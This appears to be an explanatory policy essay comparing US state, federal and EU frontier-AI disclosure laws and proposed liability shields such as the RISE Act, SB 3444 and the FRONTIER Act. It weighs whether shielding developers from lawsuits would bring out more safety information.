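New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It also requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. The legislature originally included outside audits, but negotiators removed them under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

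Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and also takes effect in January 2027. From 2028, large developers must have an outside auditor check every year whether they follow their own frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that employees must be able to report dangers anonymously and receive monthly updates on the company's response. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Legislators amended the bill to clarify that it gives private citizens no new way to sue, according to Rewind 93.5, a local radio station.

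All three states therefore chose disclosure without creating new liability to victims. They left existing injury law in place, so developers got no protection from lawsuits in exchange for publishing.

The European Union requires more disclosure. Under its AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training data, adopt a copyright policy, give technical information to companies that build on the model, and keep more detailed documentation for regulators. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever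 is higher, so a company with $30 billion in revenue could owe $900 million.

Europe comes closest to combining disclosure with liability. The AI Act provides no damages for injured people, but under the new Product Liability Directive a court can presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule.

### Protection as a reward for disclosure

Some American lawmakers have proposed giving AI developers legal protection in exchange for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over AI mistakes that injure the clients of professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish, and promptly update, a model card, the main instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and an account of its known failures and limits. A developer that acted recklessly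 would lose the protection.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a model whether two medicines are safe together, gets a wrong answer and passes it on to a patient, who is injured. Under the RISE Act, the patient could sue the pharmacist but not a developer that had met the bill's conditions. If the patient had asked a chatbot directly, the bill would not protect the developer, because no professional would have been involved. Congress has not passed the bill.

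California's SB 813, proposed in 2025, would instead have rewarded developers for having their models certified by state-approved private bodies. A certificate would have helped developers defend themselves against claims for injury or property damage. Ball's similar plan would shield certified developers from suits over users' misuse, though they would remain liable under civil rights and consumer protection law. Several private bodies would compete to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care.

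Under Ball's plan, the public might learn little more than which developers had a certificate, but developers could learn from each other's failures. Ball points out that rivals who share safety information directly may violate antitrust law, so they need a go-between, and a certifier could be one.

The boldest proposed liability shield was Illinois's SB 3444, which state senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. It would have protected frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did more than $1 billion in property damage, including attacks with biological or nuclear weapons. According to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026), a developer would have qualified if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally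 or recklessly.

This could have made a larger disaster cheaper for the developer. If a careless developer's model seriously injured 99 people and each was entitled to $2 million, the developer would owe $198 million, but it would owe nothing if the model injured one more person. Anthropic could pay for a disaster many times larger than the bill's $1 billion threshold. The shield would have been easier to defend if it had covered only losses too large for any company to pay, since the threat of damages is weak there anyway.

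OpenAI backed the bill, while Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's head of state policy, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane later said that the company's blanket support had been an oversight and that it had never supported the shield, according to Askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. Both companies went on to support SB 315, the audit law that Illinois passed instead.

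### Liability in the federal proposals

In March 2026 the White House proposed protecting developers without requiring them to publish anything in return. Its framework for Congress would bar states from penalizing a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law, according to the law firm Steptoe. Another firm, Proskauer, calls this "something like a liability shield". A third, Alston & Bird, says it is unclear how much state law the proposal would override. If read broadly, the proposal could stop the families of people killed in an AI-assisted attack from suing the developer for negligence, because most American injury claims rely on state law.

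Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have proposed a federal disclosure law that would replace state ones. Their June draft would have overridden state laws on model development for three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), these laws included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. The federal law might therefore have left the public with less information about training data.

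The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, is narrower. It would override state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports only where those rules concern catastrophic risk, so AB 2013 might survive. It would also preserve generally applicable state laws, which should allow ordinary negligence and product liability suits against developers to continue.

The FRONTIER Act would shield auditors from liability, rather than developers. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether each model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. The bill text in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar lawsuits against that organization over a catastrophe unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than civil cases usually require. This protection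 might persuade more auditors to take on frontier models. Victims could still sue the developer, and the organization could lose its licence if it approved dangerous models. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House referred the bill to committee on 23 July.

Senators have discussed combining disclosure with stronger duties. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would give developers a duty to design their models to prevent catastrophes, let the government block unsafe releases, and override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text, so outsiders could not tell whether victims could sue over a breach of that duty. Two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. In October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier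 to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

### Would a shield bring out more information?

Supporters of a liability shield argue that fear of lawsuits keeps useful information hidden. Evidence from cyber security supports this, since lawyers for hacked companies often discouraged investigators from writing down what had gone wrong.

Suppose a developer's tests show that its model often recommends dangerous doses for children. The fault will lead to $60 million in claims, and fixing it would cost $20 million. If the developer has to pay those claims, it will want to fix the fault, but also to keep the test results from claimants. Under a shield like the RISE Act's, publishing the fault would free the developer from those claims, so it would probably publish. But fixing the fault would then no longer save it any money on claims.

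Hospitals would face the claims instead, but after reading the warning they could check every dose or switch to another model. They could also agree to pay more for a corrected version, which might give the developer enough reason to fix the model. This kind of exchange can work when the people who read the disclosure also bear the risk. It would work badly under SB 3444, because people who might die in a biological weapons attack usually have no contract with the developer and can't protect themselves by reading its safety report.

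Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Liability and Insurance Comments*, argued more broadly against liability shields to the experts advising California on frontier AI. They compare AI to climate change, where scientists have understood for decades what burning fossil fuels does, but that knowledge did not make the companies selling the fuels pay for the damage. They want liability to do for AI what a carbon price would do for the climate. They call it unusual to give companies a safe harbour in return for measures as light as transparency and outside checks, and warn that a protected developer would have little reason to take any precaution the law did not specifically require.

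They also argue that insurance can't fill the gap. A developer that isn't liable for a pandemic has nothing to insure against. Even if the law required it to buy a policy, the insurer would not expect to pay for a pandemic, so it would have no reason to ask about the model's knowledge of viruses.

Schwarcz and Wolff have more confidence in disclosure. They think greater liability might lead insurers to demand symbolic safeguards that help in court without making models safer, whereas mandatory reports would show over time which safeguards work. They also identify a weakness in the comparison with carbon pricing. Weil and Arnold expect investigators will usually be able to trace harm to a particular AI system, but the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used AI to write the malware. This is a good reason to require reports, but not to give developers immunity in exchange.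 Schwarcz and Wolff also accept that liability is useful for some AI risks.

A published report can also be accurate but tell readers almost nothing. "We test for biological risks and apply appropriate safeguards" could be true of a careful developer or a careless one. SB 53 may encourage such vague wording, because a developer breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, and promising less makes that easier to avoid. The FRONTIER Act would address this by having the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks.

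Liability shields can also make evidence from inside the developer more important. Under SB 3444, a victim would have had to prove that the developer was reckless, not just careless, which usually means showing that it knew about a serious danger and went ahead anyway. The best proof would be in the developer's internal messages, which the bill did not require it to publish.

### Does publishing raise a developer's legal risk?

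Developers would have less need for a shield if publishing their safety practices already protected them in court, and Kierans and colleagues argue that it can. A developer that follows a respected published standard and documents its work has evidence of reasonable care. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good records of how a company manages risk can greatly reduce its liability. Weil and Arnold also note that developers can already argue in their defence that they complied with good practice. With this defence, unlike a safe harbour, a court can still decide that the standard was too low.

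The effect depends on what the developer published and whether it kept its word. Suppose it promised to test every model on 30,000 dangerous drug combinations and to delay any model that missed more than three.

| What happened | Likely effect if an injured patient sues |
|---|---|
| The developer ran the tests and the model missed two | Helps the developer show that it took reasonable care |
| The developer skipped the tests | Helps the patient, because the developer broke its own promise |
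| The model missed 40 and the developer published this but released it anyway | Shows that the developer knew of the danger, but also that it warned customers |
| The developer had promised only "appropriate testing" | Little effect either way |

A precise promise therefore helps a developer that keeps it and hurts one that doesn't, which is what the public should want. But a developer has to write its framework before it knows whether a future team, racing to match a rival's release, will skip a test, so its lawyers may recommend vague wording even if the company intends to be careful. The nuclear research may also be a poor guide, because experts agree much more about how to protect a nuclear site than about how to make a frontier model safe.

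Publishing a known fault can also move the legal risk to customers. A pharmacy that had read about the 40 misses would struggle to explain why no pharmacist checked the model's answers. The warning would protect the developer much less against claims by people who had no chance to read it.

Plaintiffs can use what an AI company publishes against it. Adam Raine's parents and several states rely partly on OpenAI's public statements in their suits against the company. Without a legal duty to disclose, a cautious lawyer will therefore often advise against publishing.

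### What the laws reveal and what lawsuits reveal

| Law or proposal | What outsiders could learn without suing | Effect on victims' lawsuits against developers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The public sees frameworks and model reports. The state also sees incident reports and summaries of internal risks. | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same, with faster incident reports and details of who owns the developer | None |
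| SB 315 (Illinois) | Whether an auditor thinks the developer follows its own framework | None |
| EU AI Act | The public sees a summary of the training data. Regulators can get technical documents and test results. | A violation may help prove a defect |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Redacted audit reports, and for the largest developers an outside judgment about catastrophic risk | Leaves ordinary suits in place |
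| RISE Act (proposed) | The model's main instructions and known failures | Blocks many suits over professionals' use of AI |
| SB 3444 (proposed in Illinois) | Safety and transparency reports | Blocks most suits over the largest disasters |
| Ball's plan | Which developers hold a certificate | Blocks suits over users' misuse |

Disclosure laws can reveal dangers before anyone has been hurt. A court would normally have no reason to examine a model that a developer uses only for its own research, but California receives summaries of the risks from such models every three months. A lawsuit also needs a claimant who knows that AI was involved, whereas a developer must report a critical incident even if the victims don't know that its model was involved. However, after late changes to SB 53, developers must report some kinds of incident only if they cause harm, so the state may not learn of every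 near miss.

Lawsuits reveal much more than these laws do about particular decisions. None of the laws would require a company to tell the patient who took two medicines together which version of the model had answered him, or whether an engineer had warned about that combination. The writers who sued Anthropic learned which pirate libraries it had downloaded, and a published summary of training data would probably not have listed the individual books. Discovery can also show why a company released a model despite a bad test result. A framework describes how the company planned to decide, and an audit may later show that it departed from the plan, but neither is likely to include the messages in which executives argued about the decision.

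Liability and disclosure could work well together if incident reports helped victims find evidence. For now they mostly don't, because California keeps individual reports confidential and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. An injured patient's lawyer may therefore never learn that the developer reported the same fault to the state months before the injury.
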